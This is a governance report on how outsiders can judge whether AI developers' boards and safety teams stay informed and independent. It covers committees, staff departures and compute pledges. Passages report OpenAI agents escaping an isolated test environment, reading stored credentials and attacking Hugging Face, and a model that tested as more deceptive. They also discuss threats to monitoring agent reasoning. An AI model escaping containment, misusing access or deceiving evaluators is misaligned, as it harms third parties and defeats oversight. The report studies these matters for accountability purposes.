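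Such claims rest on a 1996 case about the healthcare company Caremark. Directors breach their duty if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to them, or if they knowingly ignore its warnings. Shareholders rarely win, because they have to prove bad faith, not just carelessness. But the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing* (2021) places the Boeing ruling among recent cases in which the court found that independent directors may be personally liable after a product-safety disaster.

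Zurn let the Boeing claim proceed on both grounds. The gaps that counted against the directors convert readily into questions for an AI developer:

| Gap at Boeing | Question for an AI developer |
|---|---|
| No board committee had direct responsibility for airplane safety | Which committee has written responsibility for model safety, and does that include training and internal use as well as release? |
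| The board did not discuss safety regularly | How often does the committee meet, and did it hold an extra meeting after the last serious incident? |
| No procedure required management to report on safety, and the occasional reports it made were mostly favourable | Which events must management report, to whom, and within how many days? |
| Management saw warning signs, including employees' complaints, that never reached the board | When did directors learn of each incident in the past year, and from whom? |
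| Directors publicly described safety oversight that they had not carried out | Do the minutes support what the company tells the public? |

Boeing's audit committee dealt with risk, but it concentrated on financial risk. A developer could have the same problem if its risk committee spends its time on lawsuits and data breaches. Boeing's directors also didn't hold a call about the first crash until more than three weeks later, and attendance was optional.

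Zurn was deciding whether the case could go ahead, so she had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true. The directors settled before trial for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, and Boeing agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience and create an ombudsman for employees' concerns.

The shareholders knew so much because they had obtained hundreds of thousands of pages of Boeing's records under Section 220 before suing. *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021), the law firm's note on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, stresses that directors should document their safety oversight in a form they can hand to stockholders. Companies that followed such advice now have a safety committee, a calendar and minutes. Not having a committee is therefore a worse sign than it was in 2018, but having one proves less, since a board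 can create one mainly for legal protection.

### OpenAI's committee and its rights

OpenAI's safety and security committee is part of the foundation, but the corporation owns the models. Directors have a right to inspect only the records of the company on whose board they sit, so Kolter, the committee's chair, cannot rely on that right to see the corporation's files. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed with OpenAI when it restructured, gives him much of that access by contract. OpenAI must let him observe the corporation's board meetings and give him everything regularly shared with that board, plus anything else the board receives on AI safety.

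These rights depend on what management tells the corporation's board. If management doesn't tell that board about a failed containment test, the memorandum doesn't entitle Kolter to hear about it either. So the most serious of the Boeing gaps, in which management doesn't pass on warning signs, would remain.

The committee's powers to require safeguards and to halt a release apply even to a model below the company's own risk thresholds. A contract between the foundation and the corporation is to give it an approval right over safety matters. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not published the wording or explained what it counts as a safety matter. The definition also affects what the committee is told, because a company has no reason to report an issue it has decided isn't about safety.

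The foundation must give California's attorney general advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, and 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the corporation's mission or a reduction of its own power to appoint directors. The corporation's senior staff must be available to meet his office every quarter. Delaware's attorney general gets advance notice of significant governance changes, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Neither state's required notices include safety incidents, although the quarterly meetings in California could cover them.

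Some evidence suggests that the committee does its job. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had twice formally asked to delay a model, and that its requests for more data had caused delays on many other occasions. He reported no pushback. The informal delays are encouraging because a committee that asks for more data before approving a model is using its information rights.

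The evidence from the summer of 2026 is less reassuring. In July, the OpenAI agents that had broken out of their test environment attacked Hugging Face, an AI platform. Not For Private Gain's chronology lists several earlier warnings that the committee could have received. Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate had been using a message board since 12 May. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that it did not have to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed its cyber evaluations.

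Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this at the time. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation, which shows the committee was informed afterwards. The campaign also found no public evidence that the foundation has dedicated staff for overseeing the corporation. If it has none, part-time directors would have to find the gaps in management's account themselves. By September, a month before the deadline, the foundation had not named a second director without a seat on the corporation's board.

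OpenAI's published rules on reporting are also out of date. As of September, the company had not revised its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, so the framework didn't reflect the split between foundation and corporation or the committee's power to require safeguards. OpenAI had promised an update in August. The new text should make clear who takes a safety finding to Kolter's committee and how quickly.

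### Anthropic's committee and its trust

Anthropic's safety and risk committee has two members, so one resignation would halve it. Neither made his career in AI. Narasimhan knows about safety trials from the drug industry, and Liddell is a former Trump White House official, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL.

Most of what the committee learns about a model will come from the company's own process. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), a Fortune commentary, describes that process. Before each release, an internal team called the Frontier Red Team looks for capabilities that could help cyberattackers. The company then decides case by case whether to release, restrict or withhold the model. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final word on whether a risk assessment, or Risk Report, is adequate.

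The board and the trust must both approve a Risk Report if its case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risk that other companies' AI already poses. This gives the trustees a role in a safety decision and a reason to read the evidence. But somebody has to judge whether the case relies "heavily" on that argument, and unless the trustees see every report, the people the approval is meant to restrain will make that judgement. Sharma wants investors to ask who makes sure that the company gets both approvals before it proceeds.

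The trustees also have a right to advance notice of certain key company actions. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that Anthropic's certificate of incorporation gave them this right as holders of the Class T shares. Anthropic rewrote its certificate for the listing, so observers should check whether the new one still covers the same actions. If it covers fewer, the trustees would know less, though their power to elect directors would not change.

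The trust agreement is now public, as an exhibit to the prospectus, but few people can enforce it. According to Sharma, an outside investor or group must hold at least 10 percent of the relevant voting power for a year before suing and throughout the lawsuit. Amazon and Google probably can't sue, because Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold non-voting stock. The trustees, the company and the founders' LLC can each enforce the agreement separately. So if management stopped informing the trustees, the trustees themselves would probably have to find out and sue.

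| Arrangement | What it rests on | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Kolter's seat as observer and his access to board papers | Memorandum with California | The attorney general, in a San Francisco court |
| OpenAI committee's approval right on safety matters | Contract between foundation and corporation | The foundation; the attorney general can act if OpenAI breaks its promise to sign one |
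| Notice to California of changes to the committee's authority | Memorandum with California | The attorney general |
| Prompt reports of incidents to OpenAI's committee | No published rule | Nobody, as far as outsiders know |
| Advance notice to Anthropic's trustees | Certificate of incorporation, 2023 terms | The trustees |
| Board and trust approval of some Anthropic Risk Reports | Company policy | Nobody directly, and the board can amend the policy |
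| Anthropic's safety and risk committee | Board decision | The board |

The memorandum is a fairly firm commitment because neither OpenAI nor the attorney general can end it alone. But at both companies, the rules that matter most for early warning, which cover who tells the directors about a bad result and when, have the least legal force.

### What an outsider can count

Board papers are secret, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence. Anthropic's stock market listing makes this easier, because American listed companies must report each year how often the board met and name any director who attended less than three-quarters of the meetings. They must also report how often the audit, pay and nominating committees met. No such rule covers safety committees, though companies often report those meetings too. Anthropic's first annual proxy statement, which should appear in 2027, will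 show whether Anthropic does.

Meeting counts are easy to misread. A committee that meets twelve times a year may spend every meeting watching presentations, and a rise in meetings may mean a crisis or a new chair. A fall is a more useful warning sign, particularly if the company released more models that year. If a committee met eight times in a year with two releases and three times in a year with six, it can hardly have given each release the same scrutiny.

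Vacancies are easier to interpret. A seat may stay empty for a few months while the board searches for somebody suitable. But if a seat on a two-person committee stays empty for a year at a company that fills executive posts in weeks, that suggests the company's leaders don't mind the vacancy.

Who attends the briefings also matters. When OpenAI set up its safety committee in May 2024, Altman was a member, so safety staff who briefed it were briefing their own chief executive. He left the committee that September, when Kolter took over as chair. If an executive returned to a committee like this one, even as an observer, staff would find it harder to speak freely.

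Outsiders can often spot changes in reporting lines in job advertisements, staff announcements and professional profiles. The head of a safety team might start reporting to the head of product instead of the chief executive. Such moves are common in reorganisations and may mean little if she still briefs the board herself. If she no longer does, her findings reach the directors only after an executive with a release date to meet has edited them. Loss of direct access to the board is the most serious of these proxies and the least likely to appear in any document, so outsiders usually learn of it from the person who lost it.

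### When an independent director leaves

Director departures are easier to see, and finance researchers have studied far more of them than AI companies could provide. Listed American companies must disclose a director's resignation within four business days and describe any disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices that led to it.

Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015) found in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* that companies had worse share returns and operating results after an independent director left by surprise. These companies also made worse acquisitions and were more likely to correct their published accounts, face shareholder lawsuits and suffer an extreme fall in their share price. Investors seem to see such departures as a warning, because share prices fell when companies announced them.

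It was harder to tell whether losing the director caused the trouble or the director saw it coming. To separate the two, the researchers looked at directors' deaths, which also remove an independent director without warning, but generally for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects. If the loss itself did the damage, companies that lost a director to death should have suffered in the same way. The evidence better fitted the explanation that directors leave because they anticipate bad events, as Gocek (2017) also reports in *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?*, a digest for investment professionals.

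An earlier version, *The dark side of outside directors* (2010), suggests that outside directors who expect bad news leave because they can protect their reputation or avoid extra work by doing so, whereas an executive who quits the board will probably lose her job too. According to Business Ethics (2010), that version used 332,327 director-firm-years (each is one outside director's year at one company) from 1989 to 2004, covering 64,105 directors and 10,513 companies.

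A result from so large a sample can be reliable and still be weak evidence about any one company. Suppose, for illustration, that 3 in 100 companies run into serious trouble in a given year and that a surprise departure doubles the risk. Then 6 in 100 companies with a departure would run into serious trouble, and the other 94 would be false alarms. The likelihood ratio is only about two. A ratio that small is a reason to look for other evidence, but it doesn't justify an accusation.

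The study also didn't test for capture. Its outcomes are mostly financial, and a company under one person's control can be very profitable. But its finding about motive probably applies to AI developers too, because their independent directors can also see trouble before outsiders do and have reasons to leave quietly. When one leaves, the board loses someone who knew enough to object, and the leadership may get to influence who replaces her. A director's refusal to explain why she left is weak evidence either way, because many directors sign confidentiality agreements. A public letter of disagreement is much stronger evidence, and an observer should read it before counting how many others have left.

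### How much weight it deserves

A board's loss of information is probably the strongest sign of capture short of open defiance, because a leader who wants lasting control has to keep directors from being both independent and well informed. It can also appear early, while the directors still have the votes to respond.

But a poorly informed board is only weak evidence of a takeover. Boeing's directors lacked information on the subject that mattered most, though no faction had seized the company. Poor reporting is common in large organisations, so a developer that never had a good channel to its board may just be badly run. The evidence is much stronger when a channel that used to work closes, and stronger still if it closes soon after the board used it. If Kolter's committee asked for a delay and then began to receive test results a day before each release instead of two weeks before, neglect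 would be a poor explanation.

Restricting access to files can still have an innocent explanation. A company that has suffered a leak or a break-in may restrict sensitive files, and OpenAI had good reason to after its agents read hundreds of the company's stored credentials. An observer can ask whether the directors agreed to the restriction and whether it also applies to executives, because removing only the overseers' access shields the company from its own board's scrutiny.

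Outsiders have difficulty finding out what directors and trustees are told. Boeing's shareholders got their evidence after two crashes, and the public learned of Kolter's two delays because Musk had sued. Unless a director, a trustee or a member of the safety staff speaks up, outsiders may see the best evidence only after the lead time has gone. Outsiders can shorten the wait by asking for dates. OpenAI owes the public its first annual report on progress toward its mission, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to disclose how it kept Kolter's committee informed of incidents. A useful answer would give the date the committee first heard about the agents' message board.

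## Interpret departures and dismissals of safety staff

Safety staff can tell directors when management's account of a model is wrong, so a leader who wants to control what the board hears has a reason to want the most stubborn of them gone. Outsiders can also see a resignation far more easily than a page missing from a board briefing, though most departures are not signs that someone is taking control.

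### What has happened since 2024

In April 2024, OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. He was an ally of chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, who had reportedly played a key role in the attempt to remove Altman. Aschenbrenner disputed the charge, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

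Sutskever left in May 2024. Jan Leike, who led Superalignment with him, resigned soon afterwards and complained publicly that safety had come second to "shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team, to which it had promised a fifth of its computing power, and gave the work to other groups, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* recounts. That August, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety there were left.

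OpenAI closed two more teams over the next year and a half. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* names them as AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI, and Mission Alignment, which OpenAI disbanded in early 2026. Joshua Achiam, who led Mission Alignment, became the company's chief futurist.

In July 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research teams, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, announced that he was leaving. Achiam announced his departure the same month, after nearly nine years at the company. By mid-August, Chloé Bakalar had also left, less than a year after joining as head of ethics. According to Tom's Guide, she was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist.

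On 1 October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two days later, David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 major model releases, published an essay in The Atlantic explaining why he resigned. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his complaint that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care.

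Anthropic has had fewer public exits of this kind. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September 2026 and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of developing AI irresponsibly. Earlier that year, a safety researcher left Anthropic to take up poetry, warning that the world was in danger.

CNN reported that three people responsible for safety or model behaviour left xAI around the end of 2025, shortly before users began making sexualised images of real people with its Grok chatbot. These departures may be good evidence about xAI's safety work, but they are poor evidence of a new takeover because Musk already controlled the company. Google's best-known case is Geoffrey Hinton, who resigned in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He didn't hold a safety post and said Google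 had acted responsibly.

#### A closure that OpenAI denies

It can be hard to establish whether a team still exists. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denied this. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) shows that the two accounts differ little. In both, senior staff in existing teams now handle separate risks such as cyberattack and biological weapons. OpenAI adds that these people all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

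Nobody appears to have lost a job. The team's leader, Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic in February, moved to work on AI that improves itself. So the dispute is mostly about whether the word "disbanded" applies. An observer would learn more from whether anyone still assesses all the risks together and can refuse a release on that basis. Constantin argues that no single team now has a full view of the risks, and OpenAI could answer that Jain does.

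### Separate the exits from ordinary turnover

Many other people were leaving OpenAI at the same time. Three leaders left in April (Expansión, 2026): Kevin Weil, who ran OpenAI for Science; Bill Peebles, who ran the Sora video team; and Srinivas Narayanan, who was responsible for the technology behind OpenAI's business applications. Kate Rouch, the head of marketing, stepped down to recover from cancer. Fidji Simo, who ran the applications business, moved to a part-time advisory role because of a chronic illness. In August, Brad Lightcap left after eight years, and Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, left after eight months.

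That makes seven senior people from outside safety, compared with three from safety and ethics. The comparison would be more useful if we knew the size of each group, since three leaders could be a large share of a small safety organisation. Still, it shows that several exits in one summer are a weak signal at a company with this much turnover. Some employees saw the repeated reshuffles as a sign of instability, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), and instability affects every department.

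A departure can shift power even when its cause is innocent. When Simo left OpenAI for health reasons, Greg Brockman, the company's president and co-founder, kept the product responsibilities he had taken over during her medical leave. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) cites a CNBC report that this made him the new second-in-command and that the company did not plan to replace her. The change isn't a sign of capture, because running products is not a check on the chief executive. But an observer who looked only at the reason for Simo's exit would have missed who took over her powers.

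#### Could chance explain 14 exits out of 30?

The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that OpenAI kept 67 percent of its staff over two years, compared with 78 percent at Google DeepMind and 80 percent at Anthropic. If people leave at a steady rate, OpenAI keeps about 82 percent of its staff each year (the square root of 67 percent) and loses about 18 percent. At that rate, a group of 30, the number in Kokotajlo's 2024 count, would lose roughly five or six people a year.

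Suppose that each of the 30 leaves independently with probability p. The chance that exactly k of them go is C(30,k) × p^k × (1−p)^(30−k), where C(30,k) is the number of ways to choose k people from 30. Adding this up for every k from 14 to 30 gives the chance of losing at least 14:

| Assumption about ordinary turnover | Share leaving (p) | Expected exits | Chance of 14 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
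| Eight months at the company-wide rate | 12.5% | 4 | 1 in 220,000 |
| One year at the company-wide rate | 18% | 5 | 1 in 3,100 |
| A much more mobile group | 30% | 9 | 1 in 25 |
| Two full years at the company-wide rate | 33% | 10 | 1 in 12 |

Kokotajlo was describing exits that mostly happened within a few months of 2024, so the top two rows fit best. Even the one-year figure makes ordinary turnover a poor explanation, but it overstates the case somewhat because people noticed this team for its extreme losses. If OpenAI had 50 groups of that size, the chance that at least one would lose 14 people in a year through ordinary turnover would be about 1 in 60. Kokotajlo's figures are also approximate, and he was a former employee who had left in protest.

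The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that the departures were independent. When a respected leader resigns and the company dissolves his team, the remaining members have a shared reason to reconsider staying, and rivals know whom to recruit. Kokotajlo described the departures as people individually giving up, with no coordination. The calculation can therefore show that something happened to that group in particular, but not what. People who think their employer has become too commercial will leave whether or not anyone is taking control of it, so the likelihood ratio for capture is far smaller than the 1 in 3,100 figure suggests.

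Calculating what share of OpenAI's safety staff left in 2026 requires knowing how many it had in January and how many of them remain. Asking the company for those two numbers each year would be more useful than collecting resignation letters.

### Five facts to record about each exit

It helps to write down the same facts about each person who leaves, preferably before forming a view about why:

| What to record | More consistent with capture | Less consistent with capture |
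|---|---|---|
| Dismissed or resigned | The company dismissed her soon after she opposed a decision | She chose the date and had planned it for a long time |
| Reason stated, and to whom | She told directors or a regulator that a named person overrode a safety finding | She cited health or family, or criticised the whole industry |
| Successor's independence | The successor reports to the executive whose work she reviews | The successor has the same powers and the same access to the board |
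| Post, team or reporting line | It disappeared, or moved under the people it used to check | It continues unchanged |
| Joined a rival | She took a worse-paid job at a developer with stricter rules | She left for a large raise or to found a company |

The successor and the post matter most because they concern the check itself, whereas the other three facts mainly help to establish one person's motives. Facts about the successor and the post are also easier to confirm, because companies announce appointments and advertise vacancies. The check survives a safety lead's angry resignation if the company gives her full powers to someone equally independent, but it disappears if she retires happily and nobody replaces her.

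Moves to a rival are the hardest to interpret. *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO* (Chang, 2026) reports that Leike joined Anthropic, as several other OpenAI staff have. Their moves might reflect a judgement on OpenAI's safety work, but Anthropic also pays well. People also move the other way, as Scandinaro did. Heidecke's predecessor, Lilian Weng, left to help found the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, and leaving to found a start-up is common throughout the technology industry.

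Applied to the main cases, the scheme gives mixed results:

| Exit | How it ended | Reason given | What became of the post | Next employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, May 2024 | Resigned | Public: products had come before safety | OpenAI dissolved the team | Anthropic |
| Heidecke, July 2026 | Resigned | No complaint reported | Interim successor, new reporting line | Unknown |
| Achiam, July 2026 | Resigned | Public: he could work on AI safety from outside a lab | His old team had already gone | Unknown |
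| Coxon, September 2026 | Resigned | Public: both companies were reckless | He did not hold a safety post | Left the industry |
| Balesni, Korbak and Wang, October 2026 | Dismissed | Disputed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Robinson, October 2026 | Resigned | Public: the culture was careless | Unknown | Unknown |

Leike's resignation is stronger evidence of capture than the others, because he gave a reason and the company then closed his team. Coxon's drew far more attention but is weaker evidence. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he worked on pretraining, the phase in which a model acquires its basic knowledge, so his exit removed no check on the company's leaders. reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek article relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that he had moved from OpenAI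 to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. He found Anthropic's efforts sincere but concluded that no company could build AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. That complaint is about competition, which suggests drift rather than capture.

### OpenAI's merger of safety into research

The July 2026 reorganisation is a good test because both sides have a reasonable argument. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese in the new post of vice president of research and safety. She had been a vice president of research and the head of alignment, the work of making models do what their developers intend. Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese.

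Heidecke resigned, and neither PYMNTS nor Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reports a complaint from him or a move to a rival. OpenAI kept his post and filled it with someone who already knew the work. But the reporting line changed, and his successor answers to someone responsible for both building models and making them safe. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. The July change may therefore have removed less independence than the headlines implied.

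OpenAI's reason, according to Chen, is that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. He added in his memo that the company was training models much faster, which made coordination on safety harder than ever. He has a point about earlier involvement, because a team that first sees a model two weeks before release can do little about choices researchers made months earlier.

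The objection to the merger is that safety staff lose their role as a counterweight. Separate heads of research and safety have to take a serious disagreement to someone more senior, but one person who leads both can settle it herself, perhaps quite fairly, without the chief executive or the board's safety committee hearing about it. The merger gave Glaese and Chen more discretion. It did not obviously give more to Altman, whom both work under, except that he now has one fewer independent voice to answer.

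The obvious way to decide between these views would be to count the launches that safety staff stop, but both predict that the number will fall. If integration works, the teams fix problems early and have little left to stop. If the counterweight has gone, nobody objects. So an observer needs other evidence:

- Changes that safety staff made during training, with dates, which OpenAI could list in its safety reports. Several of these would support Chen.
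- Failures discovered after release that somebody inside had predicted. These would support the critics, especially if the prediction never left Glaese's organisation.
- The permanent appointment, and whether that person can take a finding to Zico Kolter's safety committee without going through Glaese.

On 28 September, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, Jain said that the model had done poorly on alignment tests and had been more deceptive. The cancellation counts against the claim that the merger left nobody able to stop a launch. But it came late, so it doesn't demonstrate the early influence that Chen had promised, although two months was hardly enough time for that influence to show. OpenAI was also under intense public pressure after the attack on Hugging Face, and a safety team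 may win arguments more easily under such pressure.

The critics can point to Glaese's role in the inquiry into that attack. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and staff disagreed about the scope of its work. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's report, says that Glaese wanted to make sure outside groups couldn't see OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. Protecting trade secrets is a legitimate aim, but one executive now had to weigh it against the inquiry, whereas a separate head of safety could have argued only for the inquiry.

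More evidence may come from California's lawsuit against OpenAI. The suit, filed in November, alleges about 80 incidents that showed a loss of control and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the state obtains internal messages through the case, they may show who overruled whom before and after July.

### The dismissals of October 2026

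A dismissal usually deserves more weight than a resignation, because the company chose it. But the company and the people it dismissed may give different reasons. OpenAI says that Balesni, Korbak and Wang broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. The three believe, or suspect, that the company punished them for pressing it on safety.

They had been fighting for monitorability, the ability to check what an AI agent is planning by reading its reasoning. Current models write out much of their reasoning as they work, but some new designs could make it harder to see. On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used such a design. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher.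 Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

OpenAI's case is stronger than its critics tend to admit. It had suffered a real leak about one of its most valuable secrets, and it says it had not approved Signal for this use. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI refers to a breach beyond anything in the researchers' public letter and says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. If the company has evidence it can't publish, outsiders would see much the same thing as they see now.

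OpenAI's explanations for the firings are thin. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, saying that the company fired him over how he communicated with METR and put nothing in writing. Balesni says he had permission to discuss with Greenblatt his proposal on monitorability, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Wang says the company told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year before, and that she reported the one sensitive message she opened by mistake. A spokeswoman then told the Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

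Other employees were also questioned in the leak inquiry. If some of them worked outside safety, had used Signal with outsiders and kept their jobs, OpenAI's account would look much less credible. If OpenAI treated commercial staff just as harshly, the connection to safety work could be a coincidence, although safety researchers have more reason than most to talk to outsiders. Kolter's committee could ask for the investigation file and say publicly whether it had read the file. Financial Express reports that the researchers addressed their letter to that committee, among others.

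Korbak predicted that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. The prediction has mostly been wrong so far, because OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators on 16 November, though Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the terms narrower than those Altman promised in September.

The effect on the remaining staff doesn't depend on why OpenAI fired the three researchers. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that, according to Korbak, former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns, and that the researchers' letter makes a similar claim. The researchers have a stake in this account, but employees who don't know exactly which rule their colleagues broke will probably avoid anything that looks similar, including conversations that OpenAI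 says it wants. A written rule on how staff may talk to auditors, which Korbak has asked for, would reduce that fear with little burden on the company.

### Why the count misses people

Departures from a safety team can fall because the people who objected to leadership have already left. Suppose a team of 30 loses 14 critics in one year, and the 16 who remain have no strong objections. If two of them leave the next year for ordinary reasons, turnover falls from 47 percent to about 13 percent. The company could truthfully report that its safety team has become more stable, and an observer who tracks only departures would be reassured, even though the team has lost its strong critics.

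Some staff who object stay at the company. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's warning by saying that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan. Hubinger kept his job. That a senior employee can say this in public is reassuring. Observers should notice if such statements stop, because a year without resignations or public disagreement is more worrying than a year with several of each.

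Exit agreements can keep departing staff from voicing concerns. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, at great expense to his family. After the story was published, Altman apologised and OpenAI said it would release former employees from those terms. Observers therefore can't infer much from a quiet departure before then, because the person may have had serious criticisms but stayed silent to keep their equity.

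Agreements of this kind could return in milder forms, such as a severance payment in exchange for discretion. So it is worth asking people who have just left whether they signed anything that limits what they can say, and what they would have lost by refusing. If they say they can't answer, it helps to record that next to the reason they gave for leaving.

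## Measure the compute, money and authority given to oversight teams

A leader can weaken a safety team without losing anyone from it. If researchers can't get enough computing power (compute) for their experiments, they will find fewer problems and directors will hear about fewer, even though the organisation chart looks the same. Companies revisit compute allocations several times a year, so anyone who can see the figures could notice a decline well before the first resignation.

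### OpenAI's promise of 20 percent

The best-documented case is OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI launched the team in July 2023 and promised in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people.

When Jan Leike resigned as the team's co-leader ten months later, he wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Palazzolo's *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, he also complained that it had too little say over the company's work. Within days, Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it had never received close to 20 percent.

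The team got its compute through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews, but leadership routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's questions.

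Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike, thanking him and describing an approach to safety that relies more on testing models in development than on theories about future ones. That may be a sensible research strategy, but it is also a reason to give Superalignment less than the company had promised.

In July 2024, members of the U.S. Senate (2024) asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge. The company said it would, but described the pledge more broadly. In a post reproduced by NDTV, Altman promised "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". He had some basis for this, because OpenAI said in its 2023 announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also described the new team's work as an addition to existing safety work on products such as ChatGPT. If OpenAI counts that existing work, it could reach 20 percent without giving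 alignment researchers any more chips.

The refusals are only weak evidence that somebody was taking control, though they are good evidence that OpenAI valued the work less than it claimed. Five of Kahn's sources said the problems got worse after the board tried to remove Altman in November 2023. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, had voted for the removal and never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. A faction withholding compute from a defeated rival's team would produce the same pattern. But another source said the shortage had existed from the start, which suggests ordinary competition for scarce chips. The sources were anonymous, and none is reported to have traced the refusals to Altman.

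### Why outsiders couldn't check the pledge

OpenAI didn't say how much compute it had secured by July 2023, so nobody outside knew what the 20 percent was a percentage of. One of Kahn's sources said that even the team never learned how to calculate its share. That share could have been 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

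Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing capacity. On the first reading, alignment research would get 20 units a year, and on the second it would get 5. The base was fixed on the day of the announcement, while the company kept growing. If its capacity grew fivefold, to 500 units, 20 units would be 4 percent of the total. OpenAI could therefore keep its promise while giving alignment research far less than the fifth of its total compute that many readers expected.

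The four-year period made it hard to say that OpenAI had broken the promise, because it could claim that most of the compute would come later. But a team that gets its chips in the fourth year can't help with the models the company built in the first three. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its compute between making models more capable, safety research and customers. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces later risk, so when its compute comes out of what customers would have used, the model favours spending it early under its baseline assumptions. The model's catastrophe probabilities are assumed rather than measured, but its argument about timing is reasonable.

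A pledge would need to specify an amount, a period, a recipient and someone to confirm it for outsiders to be able to check it. For example, a company could pledge at least 10 percent of its research compute each quarter to staff who report to the head of alignment, and the board's safety committee could publish whether the company met the pledge.

### Share, quantity and the power to delay

Even a precise number can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. For example, a developer might give its oversight teams 20 of its 100 units of compute, then 40 of 500 two years later. Their share would fall from 20 percent to 8 percent, but their compute would double, so they could run about twice as many experiments of the same size.

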